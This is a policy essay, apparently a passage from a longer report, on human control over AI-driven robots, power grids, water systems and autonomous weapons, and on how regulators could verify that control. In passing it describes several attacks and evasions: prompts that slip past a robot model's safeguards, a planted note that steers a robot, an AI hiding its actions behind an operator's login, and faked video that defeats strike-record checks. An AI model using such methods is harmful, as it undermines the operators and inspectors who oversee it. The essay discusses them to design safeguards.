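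This attacker had to be nearby, so could not have used the flaw alone to take over every robot at once. But the flaw shows that a written requirement may achieve little. The robots encrypted the wireless link, as one of RAND's sample rules would require, but they all used the same secret key. To catch this, an inspector would have to check that one robot's key didn't work on another of the same model. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues nevertheless rated the G1's security as the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot.

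If robots from a dozen manufacturers run the same AI model, a trick that gets past its safeguards might work on all of them. Carolina Parada, DeepMind's head of robotics, says in The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* that she wants to "build the intelligence layer that can be used by every robot". DeepMind has released a test of hundreds of harmful requests disguised as normal ones. Its Gemini 4 Argon model resisted 99.5 per cent of them, compared with 82 per cent for an earlier robotics model, 凤凰网科技 reports. Even so, an attacker needs only one request that works and can then repeat it on every robot running the model.

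Such an attack wouldn't require a software update. Perlo and colleagues warn that somebody could arrange a scene in front of a robot's camera so that the model responds with a dangerous action. One of XDOF's tasks requires the robot to follow an instruction on a red sticky note, a useful skill that a stranger might exploit by writing their own note.

### RAND's own doubts

Vermeer and colleagues concede that most, if not all, restrictions would have an economic cost. They expect the benefits of strength, mobility and intelligence to outweigh the risks in most settings, though these abilities make a robot more useful to attackers as well as to its owner. They also regard dependence on Chinese robots as a security risk in itself, and restrictions that slowed American firms could increase that dependence. Requiring imported robots to meet the same standards would reduce this problem in the United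 States, but not in other markets.

Others doubt the need for new robot laws. *Make Room for Robots* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) points out that robots could help housebound older people, inspect infrastructure and do dangerous work, and urges local officials to start with the powers they already have. That seems sensible for delivery robots that block pavements, but a city council can do little about a malicious update that reaches robots across the country.

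According to the paper, inspectors also probably could not keep up with the number of robots. Checking hardware looks manageable. If inspectors tested one robot in a hundred and spent half a day on each, a million robots would keep about 23 inspectors busy for a year, and the 80 million allowed under Plan A's US cap would need about 1,800. Software is harder to check because a certificate may be out of date within weeks. In XDOF's tests, a newer model doubled the success rate in two months. A regulator would have to require new tests whenever a robot changed models, and developers now release new models every few months.

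Some companies would cheat, and others would follow a rule's wording but defeat its purpose. Vermeer and colleagues still want governments to build the necessary institutions now, while manufacturers can change their designs cheaply.

### Self-regulation by roboticists

Roboticists could act before governments do. Righetti and Boulanin (2026) argue in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* that robotics has far less guidance on misuse than nuclear or biological research, even though almost any motivated group can build a crude mobile weapon from open designs and ordinary parts. Ukrainian manufacturers, for example, use the open-source flight software Betaflight in attack drones.

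Proposed safeguards include teaching engineers about misuse, rewarding researchers who assess the risks of their work, restricting access to the most dangerous code and data, and agreeing on red lines. Access checks could resemble those of gene-synthesis companies, which ask customers who they are and what they want the material for. Risk assessments would weigh how easily someone could misuse the work and how much harm could follow, so finished drone software would need more care than an open design for a surgical robot.

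Voluntary rules can apply across borders without a treaty, and the people who write them understand the machines. Boston Dynamics already forbids customers to arm its general-purpose robots. It has also joined Unitree, Agility Robotics and other companies in an open letter calling for regulation of armed robots. Righetti and Boulanin consider these efforts very narrow, and the letter would not have prevented the flaw in Unitree's robots. Most users of ROS, a widely used set of open-source robot software, also acknowledge that they don't invest enough in security.

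Enforcement is the main weakness. Righetti and Boulanin accept that self-imposed red lines might not provide a firm legal basis for holding offenders to account. They suggest that developers could put the limits into licences, then sue or blacklist violators, or refuse them software updates. None of this would stop an armed group that had already downloaded the code. Refusing updates works only if the manufacturer keeps control over robots it has sold, and an attacker who broke into the manufacturer's systems could gain the same control.

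## Keeping people in charge of power grids and water systems

An AI system that can open the switches of a power grid or set the pumps at a waterworks can affect the physical world without controlling any robots. Engineers already operate much of this equipment by computer, so a utility could give an AI system control of it by changing a few software permissions.

In December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries met in a closed session in London to discuss what AI should never be allowed to do. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* describes the session, which was part of the Athens Roundtable, a series of international meetings on AI and the rule of law. One proposed red line would deny advanced AI models direct access to critical infrastructure or executive control over it. AI could recommend actions but never execute them without a person. A looser version would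 "strictly limit or prohibit" autonomous control in fields such as energy and water.

Neither version has any legal force. The Future Society, which organised the meeting, presents the red lines as ideas that gathered notable support, not as a consensus.

The participants worried most that people keep finding ways to use prompts to bypass language models' safeguards. Anyone who tricked a model running a water system could control that system, perhaps without the operators noticing. Participants also feared that a single error could spread from one system to the next.

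They acknowledged that adopting AI slowly could put a country at a large disadvantage, and that governments might therefore refuse to bind their own utilities. How much a utility would lose by requiring human approval depends on the task. A forecast of tomorrow's demand is nearly as useful when the AI only advises operators, because they have hours to act on it. But a battery that should respond to a failed power station within a second is useless if it has to wait for approval.

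People also make mistakes. In September 2011 a technician in Arizona skipped a step while switching equipment at a substation, and a chain of failures cut power to about 2.7 million customers within eleven minutes. Software that could block a dangerous step might have prevented this, but a strict reading of the Athens line would forbid software from blocking a step, because that is itself an action.

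### Equipment that acts before people can

A grid's wires store almost no energy, so generation has to match demand from moment to moment. When a large power station fails, the frequency of the alternating current drops. If it drops too far, other power stations disconnect to protect their equipment, and the whole grid can go down. On 28 April 2025 the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed less than half a minute after the first large loss of generation, too quickly for any operator to have read and approved a recommendation.

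Grids depend on equipment that acts without human input. Relays disconnect a damaged line in about a tenth of a second. Controls at power stations raise output within seconds when the frequency falls, and if that isn't enough, other relays cut power to whole districts to save the rest of the grid. Utilities relied on such devices long before anyone worried about AI. A rule against all automatic action would make a modern grid impossible to run.

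An obvious solution is to exempt equipment that follows fixed rules. A relay compares a measurement with a setting that an engineer chose, and the engineer can test the relay against likely faults. It is much harder to predict what a machine-learning model will do in conditions missing from its training data.

But the two are starting to mix. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and its partners, covers the use of AI in computers that run physical equipment. It notes that some modern controllers already contain small pre-trained models, which spot anomalies, balance loads or keep equipment in a safe state.

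A more workable rule would let people approve limits instead of individual actions. Engineers might allow an AI system to change a battery's output by up to 50 megawatts for ten minutes whenever the grid frequency leaves a stated range. Within those limits, the system would act without further approval. A utility could set the limits so wide that they permitted almost anything, so a regulator would have to review the limits as well as the actions.

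### Which decisions can wait for a person

The table sorts grid tasks by the time available and suggests the highest authority level a rule could sensibly give to AI. The times are typical and vary between grids.

| Task | Time available | Who or what acts today | Highest authority for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting a damaged line | About a tenth of a second | Relays | Act alone, within tested limits |
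| Steadying the frequency after a power station fails | Up to about 30 seconds | Power station controls and batteries | Act alone, within tested limits |
| Correcting the remaining imbalance | Seconds to minutes | Central control software | Act alone, up to a cap in megawatts |
| Setting each power station's output | Often five minutes | Software, with operators able to step in | Act unless vetoed, up to a cap in megawatts |
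| Ordering cuts to customers' supply | Minutes | Operators, with relays as a last resort | Advise only |
| Switching off lines for repair | Hours to days | Operators and field crews | Act after approval |
| Restarting a grid after a blackout | Hours to days | Operators and field crews | Act after approval |
| Changing relay settings or control software | Days to weeks | Engineers | Advise only |

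Choosing the settings (the last row of the table) is slow, but it determines what the fast equipment in the top rows will do. An AI system that could rewrite the settings would therefore control that equipment too.

Of the decisions a person still has time to make, ordering cuts to customers' supply allows the least time. Early on 15 February 2021, during a winter storm, the frequency of the Texas grid stayed below 59.4 hertz for four minutes and 23 seconds. Had it stayed there for nine minutes, more power stations could have disconnected automatically, and the whole grid might have gone down. Operators ordered local utilities to cut off large numbers of customers, and the frequency recovered. An AI system might have recommended the cuts sooner, but somebody should answer to the public for deciding who loses heating in a winter storm.

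Setting the output of power stations is harder to classify. Many grids recalculate it every five minutes. If each round produced 20 instructions, an operator would have to approve one every 15 seconds and would soon stop reading them. Letting operators veto instructions, and capping how much the AI can change, would probably keep them more attentive than asking them to approve thousands a day.

Water systems usually give people more time to respond than power grids do, because tanks and pipes hold hours of supply. In February 2021 an operator at the waterworks in Oldsmar, Florida, saw the setting for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical, jump from 100 parts per million to 11,100. The operator changed it back at once. Officials said the water would have taken at least a day to reach anyone's tap, and that other checks would probably have caught the change. They first blamed a hacker, though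 a former city manager later said an employee had probably caused the change by mistake. A rule could easily require a person to approve any large change in chemical dosing, since the delay would do little harm.

### Where AI advises and where it acts

According to CISA, the AI in the layers closest to the machinery is mostly predictive models that detect faults or estimate when equipment will need repair. Language models are mostly used in the business offices, sometimes on data copied out of the control network. Suppliers are also building AI into control equipment, including models that predict how a grid's frequency will change. Some of these devices need an internet connection, which gives attackers another way in.

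Western control rooms have mostly used AI for advice. Britain's grid operator has used machine-learning forecasts of solar power. TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, has developed a tool that suggests how to reroute power around overloaded lines. In 2025 California's grid operator announced a trial of Genie, a generative AI program that analyses reports of equipment outages.

China has pushed large models into the power industry faster and more centrally. State Grid, which supplies most of the country, launched its Guangming model in December 2024 to help with planning, maintenance and dispatch, and China Southern Grid has a rival model called Big Watt. In September 2025 the government set a goal of at least five specialised large models in deep use across power grids, generation, coal, and oil and gas by 2027. Chinese utilities also run "self-healing" local networks, which find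 a fault, isolate it and reconnect the neighbouring streets without waiting for a dispatcher. Much of this automation follows fixed rules, as does similar equipment in Chattanooga, Tennessee.

AI acts more independently outside the control rooms. Tesla's Autobidder software, for example, decides when large batteries should buy and sell electricity and sends them the instructions. A rule that covered only the grid operator's control room would not apply to thousands of batteries, car chargers and heat pumps that other companies control, which together can move as much power as a large power station.

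### Europe's high-risk category

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a binding rule, but it doesn't reserve any decision for people. It treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a "safety component" in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Article 14 requires the developer to design such a system so that people can oversee it, override its output and stop it. A system could comply with this if it acts unless a person vetoes it, or even if it acts alone under supervision.

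These duties don't apply yet. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an amending law moved their start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems on the market by then are exempt unless somebody substantially modifies them, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private utility could therefore buy an AI controller in November 2027 and run it for years outside the rules. How long the exemption lasted would depend largely on whether replacing the underlying model counted as a substantial modification.

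The high-risk category is also narrow. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing from an Irish law firm, summarises draft guidelines that the European Commission put out for consultation until June 2026. Under the draft, a system counts as high-risk only if it directly protects the infrastructure from physical harm and is used by an organisation that the government has designated as a critical entity. The same software would not be high-risk at a small water company without that designation.

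The Commission's examples show that whether an AI system counts as high-risk has little to do with how much authority it has. A system that monitors grid stability by looking for anomalies in data is high-risk, even if it only alerts an operator. So is one used to guard the perimeter of electricity sites. A system that forecasts demand to make the grid more efficient is not high-risk, as long as separate equipment handles safety.

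Suppose an AI system sets the output of a hundred power stations to keep costs down. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, does not count systems meant solely for "performance optimisation" or "automation" as fulfilling a safety function, and it lets the developer define what a system is for. That suggests this system falls outside the high-risk category. But the amended definition, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, also covers any component whose failure "endangers the health and safety of persons or property", and a malfunction in this system could black out a country. Until regulators or courts settle which reading prevails, developers have a reason to call such products optimisers.

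The law firm Cuatrecasas notes that keeping a person in the loop doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category either. The Act exempts tools that do only preparatory work, but in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), the European Commission considers that a system meant to give a specific recommendation plays "a decisive role" in the decision and so doesn't qualify. The Commission is stricter here than the Athens proposal, which treats recommendations as safe.

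### Montana's missing off switch

In January 2025, state senator Daniel Zolnikov introduced *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) in the Montana Legislature. The bill would have required anyone using AI to control a critical infrastructure facility to be able to disable the AI and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time". They would also have had to test a plan for running the facility without the AI every year.

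The final bill contained neither duty. Montana Legislature records show that Zolnikov requested the amendment that replaced the shutdown requirement with a risk management policy. The governor signed the bill on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). The tracker still lists the bill as "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure".

As passed, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires the operator only to write a reasonable policy that considers a recognised framework. The operator may write the policy after the AI is in control and doesn't have to show it to anyone. The Act sets no deadline or penalty. It applies only to AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in, a "consequential decision", which it doesn't define. It also exempts chatbots that make recommendations if they have an acceptable use policy.

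The amendment may also make a future off-switch rule harder to defend. The Act's main purpose is to limit government restrictions on computing by requiring them to serve a compelling public interest. The original bill named the ability to shut down an AI system and restore human control as one such interest. The final Act names only the writing of a policy. It allows other interests, but a state agency that wanted to require an off switch would have to argue that the switch serves one.

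### Advice from nine agencies, and older rules for grid operators

The CISA guidance contains most of what Montana removed, but it is voluntary. Nine agencies from seven countries published it on 3 December 2025. They advise utilities to limit active control by AI without a person in the loop, and to make sure any process using AI can fall back on ordinary automation or manual operation. They also say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for utility equipment.

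The agencies rely less on human approval than the Athens proposal does. They warn that when AI directly influences control, a problem can grow before operators notice it. False alarms can wear operators down, and people who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment by hand. The agencies recommend training staff to check an AI system's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or the sound and feel of a machine. They also recommend that utilities write contracts that let them switch off AI features in equipment they buy.

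North America already has binding rules for grid operators, though they were not written with AI in mind. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards, and US utilities that break them can be fined more than $1 million a day. Grid operators must staff their real-time control desks with NERC-certified people. The standards define an operating instruction as a command from operating personnel and require operators to assess the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes.

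These rules guarantee that a qualified person is in the room, but not that the person is in charge. A certified operator might break no rule by watching an AI system run the grid all night, as long as the assessments took place and somebody remained responsible. NERC could close much of this gap by stating which commands must come from a person. It already has auditors, certificates and fines, so it could enforce such a rule sooner than a new agency could.

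### Twenty jurisdictions without a ban

Few governments outside the United States and China have gone even this far in rules aimed at general-purpose AI (models that can do many kinds of task). *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills from places such as the EU, the UK, India, Japan and Brazil. None of the 127 prohibitions it lists concerns autonomous control of infrastructure.

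Those countries may still restrict AI control of their grids through rules the study didn't cover. It looked only at rules directed at general-purpose AI, so it would miss an electricity regulation that required a human operator. It also excluded defence and national security law, which may contain some rules on infrastructure. One author works at The Future Society, which has an interest in showing that red lines are missing, but the team searched the original legal texts and had outside experts check the results for each jurisdiction.

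The nearest match was India's 2025 AI governance guidelines, which recommend human approval of critical autonomous actions but are not law. Schwab and colleagues count this approval as a safeguard against loss of control. An assessment framework in the Australian state of New South Wales asks government agencies whether they can shut an AI system down without resistance.

They also found that 56 per cent of the prohibitions don't specify who would notice a breach, and that no country has a binding duty to report near misses involving general-purpose AI. The lack of a reporting duty is serious for power grids. If an AI system issued a disastrous command and an operator cancelled it, the incident would cause no harm and might never reach a regulator, even though it is the kind of early sign that a tripwire needs.

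### Megawatts without approval

A regulator could start by measuring how much power an AI system can add or remove without a person's approval. The measure should cover only systems based on machine learning, because conventional programs already dispatch whole grids every five minutes. It should record what these systems are able to do rather than what they have done.

The red line for power grids could be set at 3,000 megawatts, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. The grid of continental Europe keeps enough fast reserve to survive a sudden loss of that size. If one AI model could change more than that by itself, a single fault or hijacking could exceed what the grid is built to withstand. If the capacity under a model's control doubled every year and a regulator needed 18 months to respond, the timing rule would put the trigger level at about 1,060 megawatts.

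As with robots, the regulator would have to add up everything one AI model can command, even across several companies. A battery also counts twice, because switching it from charging at 100 megawatts to discharging at 100 megawatts changes the power balance on the grid by 200 megawatts.

A tripwire measured in megawatts would miss some risks. The grid collapse in Spain and Portugal came from voltage that rose out of control, not from a shortage of power, so an AI system that managed voltage could be dangerous even if it dispatched very little power. A regulator would need a separate list of the voltage controls and relay settings that AI can change.

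Inspectors could find breaches by comparing the commands that breakers and power stations received with the approvals operators gave. CISA recommends that logs identify an AI system separately from human users and other machines, which would make this comparison possible. The comparison would fail if the AI used an operator's login, so inspectors should also look for implausibly quick approvals.

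As with robot fleets, a utility should have to give notice before it lets an AI system act on more equipment, because even a perfect log would show the change of authority only afterwards. If the change would take the system past the trigger level, the utility should also have to wait for an answer before making it.

### How often operators say no

The share of AI recommendations that operators overrule could help show whether they still review the advice before approving it, but it isn't enough on its own. If the share falls from 8 per cent to 0.5 per cent in a year, the advice may have improved, or the operators may have stopped reading it, making approval a formality, as critics fear will happen with the use of force.

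Deliberate tests can show whether operators catch an AI's bad recommendations. Airport security systems insert false images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. A grid operator could do the same in a training simulator by mixing bad recommendations with good ones. If operators miss one bad recommendation in ten, a test containing 20 bad ones has an 88 per cent chance of exposing at least one miss. Operators will be more alert in a simulator than on a quiet night shift, so they probably miss more in real work. A utility whose operators failed the test could cut the number of recommendations, or take the AI off the most dangerous tasks until the operators passed.

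### The time it takes to go back to manual

Requiring human approval protects a city only if people can still run the system when they refuse. They may have to do so without working computers, as in Ukraine on 23 December 2015, when attackers broke into three electricity distribution companies and took over the operators' computers. The attackers opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. They also wiped computers, disabled the devices that connected the control rooms to the substations, and flooded a call centre with fake calls so that customers couldn't report the outages.

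The operators could no longer close the breakers from their screens. The companies sent crews to close them by hand at the substations, and restored power within about six hours. They kept running parts of their networks manually for months while they repaired their systems. The attackers were people, but manual control would also work against a faulty or hostile AI system, as long as the crews knew what to do and could still operate the breakers by hand.

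Many grids might not manage as well as Ukraine's. Its companies had staff who were used to working at substations, while a more automated utility may have let such people go. Suppose a utility has 300 substations and 30 crews, and each crew needs an hour to reach a substation and take it over. Switching every substation to manual operation would take ten hours. The batteries that power a substation's relays and breakers often last about eight hours, so some substations would lose that power before a crew arrived. The utility would need at least 38 crews to reach them all within eight hours. If it had cut the number to 15 because AI made crews seem unnecessary, the switch would take 20 hours, and the shortage would not be apparent during normal operation.

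The trigger should depend on how long the system can keep running without its controls. For a water company, that might be the number of hours its tanks can supply the town. When hackers got into a controller at a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, in November 2023, the staff switched to manual operation and customers kept their water.

NERC's standards already contain a similar deadline. A grid operator that loses its control centre must have a backup working within two hours, and must test the backup every year. But the backup centre may run the same software, so an operator could pass every test and still not know whether it can manage without AI.

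A better drill would switch off the AI on part of the network and have people run that part for a day. This would take staff time and reduce efficiency somewhat, and a badly planned drill could cause an outage, so utilities would need to start small. If a utility failed the drill, the AI system could automatically lose its authority to act on that part of the network and go back to giving advice until the utility had hired and trained enough people to pass. Unlike emergency shutdown powers, this restriction would take effect while everything was still working.

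## Human control over autonomous and nuclear weapons

Like grid operators, militaries face some threats that leave no time for a person to approve the response. A ship's gun, for example, has seconds to shoot down an incoming missile. But a weapon that spends hours searching a wide area for targets could usually wait for a person's approval, and many governments want a treaty that defines when it must.

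Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Since 2014 governments have discussed such weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states that already restricts landmines and bans blinding lasers. Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

### Ban some weapons and regulate the rest

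Most governments that want a new treaty favour banning the autonomous weapons that nobody could use acceptably and setting conditions on all the others. According to Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), the UN and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asked in August 2026 for bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those so unpredictable that their operators can't foresee what an attack will do. An autonomous weapon that attacked only tanks or radars would stay legal, subject to limits on its use.

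The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) treats people and objects differently as targets for autonomous weapons. A weapon that targets people would have to distinguish fighters from civilians and from soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, and the ICRC struggles to imagine realistic combat in which it could do so safely. Armed groups and police forces might also acquire such weapons. Among objects, the ICRC would allow attacks only on those that are military by nature, such as missiles and warships. A tank remains a military object, but a civilian bus that carries troops in the morning may be full of commuters by the time the weapon finds it.

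A CCW group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (the GGE on LAWS) has spent three years on a possible text. Its draft *Rolling text* (December 2025) defines an autonomous weapon much as above, and adds that a weapon still counts if a person set the description of its targets beforehand. The draft would prohibit using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. It does not ban targeting people, and a later version dropped the restriction to objects that are military by nature.

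The draft's prohibitions mostly repeat the law of war, which already forbids indiscriminate attacks. Its conditions on how armies may use the weapons it doesn't ban go beyond that law.

### What meaningful human control would require

The ICRC and many campaigners want "meaningful human control", while the GGE on LAWS draft uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Neither phrase specifies what a soldier should do, but the draft also lists measures that do. Under these measures, a person must assess whether the attack is legal, and those in charge must limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. The weapon must not be able to change its mission significantly by itself, for example by learning as it goes. People must be able to deactivate it in time, or it must disable itself.

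Suppose an officer sends a drone to patrol four square kilometres for 30 minutes and attack up to three tanks. If the officer knows the area and the drone's weaknesses, this could satisfy the draft, although nobody chooses the individual tanks.

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann propose a stricter standard that would require a human decision for each use of force. They wrote the paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics. Every strike would require an accountable commander who can distinguish fighters from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment. The operator would take one unmistakable action to select the target and another to attack it. If the system didn't provide enough information, the commander would have to hold fire.

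Both standards can claim to require human control. One argument for the looser standard is that a gunner can't call back an artillery shell either, and nobody considers artillery autonomous. But a shell lands roughly where the gunner aimed it, while the drone's choice of tank depends on what it meets during those 30 minutes. The officer can foresee less as the mission gets longer and the area gets wider. The draft requires limits on duration and area but gives no figures. If a treaty set them at, say, one hour and ten square kilometres, an inspector would at least have specific limits to check.

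The stricter standard is clearer about who decides, but it has serious military drawbacks. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* points out that autonomous weapons could keep working when the link to the operator fails, and could help armies that are short of soldiers. Requiring a person for every strike gives up much of both advantages. Read literally, the ban on relying on preprocessed data might also rule out ordinary thermal cameras, which process their images before anyone sees them.

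Gubrud and Altmann would make one exception, for systems that defend inhabited places or vehicles against missiles and shells arriving too fast for people to react. Even these would have to wait for a human decision for as long as safety allowed, and they could never fire at people.

### Two more years of talks

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Later that month, at the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared, according to an automatic transcript. The chair said the agreed text still contained a definition, a requirement for human judgement and control, and measures on accountability.

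The CCW's five-yearly review conference then met in Geneva from 16 November into the early hours of 21 November to decide what to do with the text. The members gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an international instrument. They put off deciding whether it would be legally binding until the drafting is finished, Jurist reported. The members settled on "elaborate" because some countries had objected to "negotiate", the conference president told AFP (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026).

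Counts of the states that wanted more depend on the question:

- 130 had at some time expressed general support for a binding instrument, by September 2026, in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).
- 76 had backed negotiations based on the experts' text, including 70 of the CCW's 128 members.
- 98 were on the list halfway through the conference, in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes this group as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

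*States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Farge, 2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push, and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it.

The United States preferred voluntary norms. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the United States and Russia both argue that existing law is sufficient. In September Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for preventive restrictions, that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. Farge reports that Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal sessions in November. China had welcomed the experts' report and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept.

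Russia's argument about harm is plausible, because a weapon that recognised tanks reliably might kill fewer bystanders than a frightened gunner would. But if each state could choose its own form of control, one could call a single signature on a week-long mission "human control", and no other state could prove a breach. Existing law is similarly weak as a tripwire, because the legality of an attack depends on what commanders knew and intended, which outsiders seldom learn.

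Some observers and former military officers want states to prepare for talks outside the CCW. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines took their talks outside the CCW in the 1990s and had a treaty within about a year. There is also support for such talks on autonomous weapons, since 163 states backed a General Assembly resolution on the subject, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the mine ban. A treaty without them could stigmatize autonomous weapons, but it would not bind the militaries likely to own the most.

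### American policy, and weapons in use

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in 2023. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It bans no type of autonomous weapon, but senior officials must review most new ones before development and again before they enter service. The deputy secretary can waive the review if the military need is urgent. The Pentagon has resisted limits set by its suppliers, most openly in its dispute with Anthropic.

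Gubrud and Altmann found that the 2012 version let an operator "select" targets that a machine had proposed, but its definition of selecting didn't say what the operator had to do. Moving a cursor onto one of several vehicles might count, as might saying "go" when the machine proposed only one.

Nobody outside the armed forces knows how often autonomous weapons have killed people. In August 2026 the UN and the Red Cross hadn't confirmed any use in battle, according to ICTJ's *UN and Red Cross Step Up Call for International Rules* (2026). Three months later Farge reported growing alarm over their use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, and the head of Stop Killer Robots told AFP that armies were already deploying the technology.

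These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because armies use weapons that could select targets by themselves, but a witness can't tell whether the software did so in a particular strike. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists 26 military systems with AI or uncrewed capabilities, based on public information from 2019 to 2024, and classifies 14 as deployed. One of the 14 is the Lancet, a Russian drone that crashes into its target and reportedly has AI-based targeting. Russia has used it widely in Ukraine. Some weapons of this kind can switch between attacking after human approval and attacking without it.

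Jamming makes it even harder to tell whether a person chose the target. If an operator picks a tank and the drone then loses its radio link, onboard software can guide it over the last few hundred metres. The operator still chose that tank, but if the software can also switch to a better target on the way, the operator may have chosen only the general area of the strike.

### The same drone with different software

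An inspector might find no physical difference between a drone that needs an operator's command to attack and one that doesn't. In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) calls it virtually impossible to confirm in advance that such a weapon can't attack on its own. Armies would refuse to show their control software to foreigners, and even if they agreed, they could load a different version after the inspectors left.

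A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would avoid this, because inspectors can see bomb bays, guns and mounting points under a wing. Altmann thinks such a ban would be the best solution for both security and verification, but that it is now too late for one. By 2024 about 40 countries had armed drones and about 30 were developing or making them.

Preparation for autonomous attack is easier to detect than the final switch to it. An army that wants to rely on it has to test it on a large scale, and Gubrud and Altmann think such programmes would be hard to hide. A reasonable tripwire would be a test in which dozens of drones manoeuvre and fire with too few operators to control them, since this would happen before the weapons reached the front. It would give less warning if an army tested mostly in simulators or in a war.

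### Sealed records of each strike

Gubrud and Altmann propose checking attacks after they happen, because inspectors can't check a weapon's software in advance. Each army would record every strike by a remotely operated weapon and keep the record private. It would also give an international treaty organisation a digital seal that shows whether anyone has since altered the record.

The seal is a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single bit of the file changes the code. Nobody can work backwards from the code to the file, so the organisation could hold millions of hashes without learning any military secrets. A device with a published design would store each hash with the time. Its inventors call it a "glass box", in contrast to the secret "black box" that holds the full record.

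The table traces an invented strike on a rocket launcher.

| Time | What happens | What the devices store |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:05 | The commander and the operator unlock the console with personal keys | Both identities, in the army's own record |
| 14:02:20 | The operator selects the launcher on the screen | The video the operator sees, a view of the operator's hands, and the command |
| 14:02:31 | The operator orders the attack | The console's glass box stores a hash of the record and the time of the order |
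| 14:02:33 | The drone fires a missile | The drone's glass box stores the time and a hash of the drone's own data |
| 14:02:34 | The console sends its hash and time to the drone | The drone's glass box stores them, as evidence that the two were in contact |
| Three weeks later | Inspectors visit the base | They copy the hashes and times, but no video |
| Eight months later | The treaty organisation asks about the strike | The army hands over the record, and inspectors calculate the hashes again |

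If the new hashes match the old ones, the army hasn't edited the record since the strike. The order's time stamp also has to be earlier than the firing, and here it is two seconds earlier. If the drone had attacked on its own, its glass box would show a missile launch with no order before it.

The organisation would choose some strikes to inspect at random and others because they looked suspicious. Altmann suggests two warning signs: a reaction too fast for a person, and a swarm that splits into more groups than the available operators could control. To keep the video from helping the enemy, inspectors could see the records after a delay of months, though probably not much more than a year. Armies already record most remote-controlled attacks, so he expects the extra cost to be negligible.

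The delay makes the scheme a poor tripwire for a fast-moving war, because an army could fight with autonomous weapons for most of a year before anyone examined the evidence. But inspectors would see the time stamps at their first visit, so a treaty could require an immediate inquiry whenever a launch had no matching order, without waiting for the video.

### Where the records fall short

A matching hash proves only that nobody changed a record after the computer sealed it, not that the record was true. A government could feed the console an artificial video of an operator's hands while software issued the commands, and the hashes would still match. Such videos are far easier to generate now than in 2013. Inspectors would have to check the cameras and wiring as well as the glass boxes. Altmann accepts that researchers still need to study cheating systematically.

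The scheme also works worst for drones that blow themselves up, which are the kind armies use most. The explosion destroys the drone's glass box, so Altmann would have the drone send its data to the control station just before the attack. The side under suspicion would then hold all the evidence. If jamming had cut the link, which is when an army would most want the drone to act alone, no data would arrive. A treaty could count a missing record as a breach, but armies would then be in breach whenever enemy jamming blocked the data.

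An unregistered weapon leaves no record to sample, so other evidence would have to reveal it. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann propose adding routine inspections of factories and bases, along with each country's own intelligence. The other side in the war could also provide evidence. If it counted 1,200 drone strikes in a month and the glass boxes held 1,000 orders, investigators would know to look for the other 200.

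Even an honest, complete record can't show whether the operator thought about the decision to attack. In the invented strike, eleven seconds passed between selecting the launcher and ordering the attack. The operator may have spent them checking for civilians or waiting for a confirmation box to appear. In 2024, Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine +972 that they had often spent about 20 seconds on each person an AI system called Lavender had marked as a target. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and said such systems were only tools for analysts. A sealed record of those approvals would have shown a named human giving a deliberate command each time.

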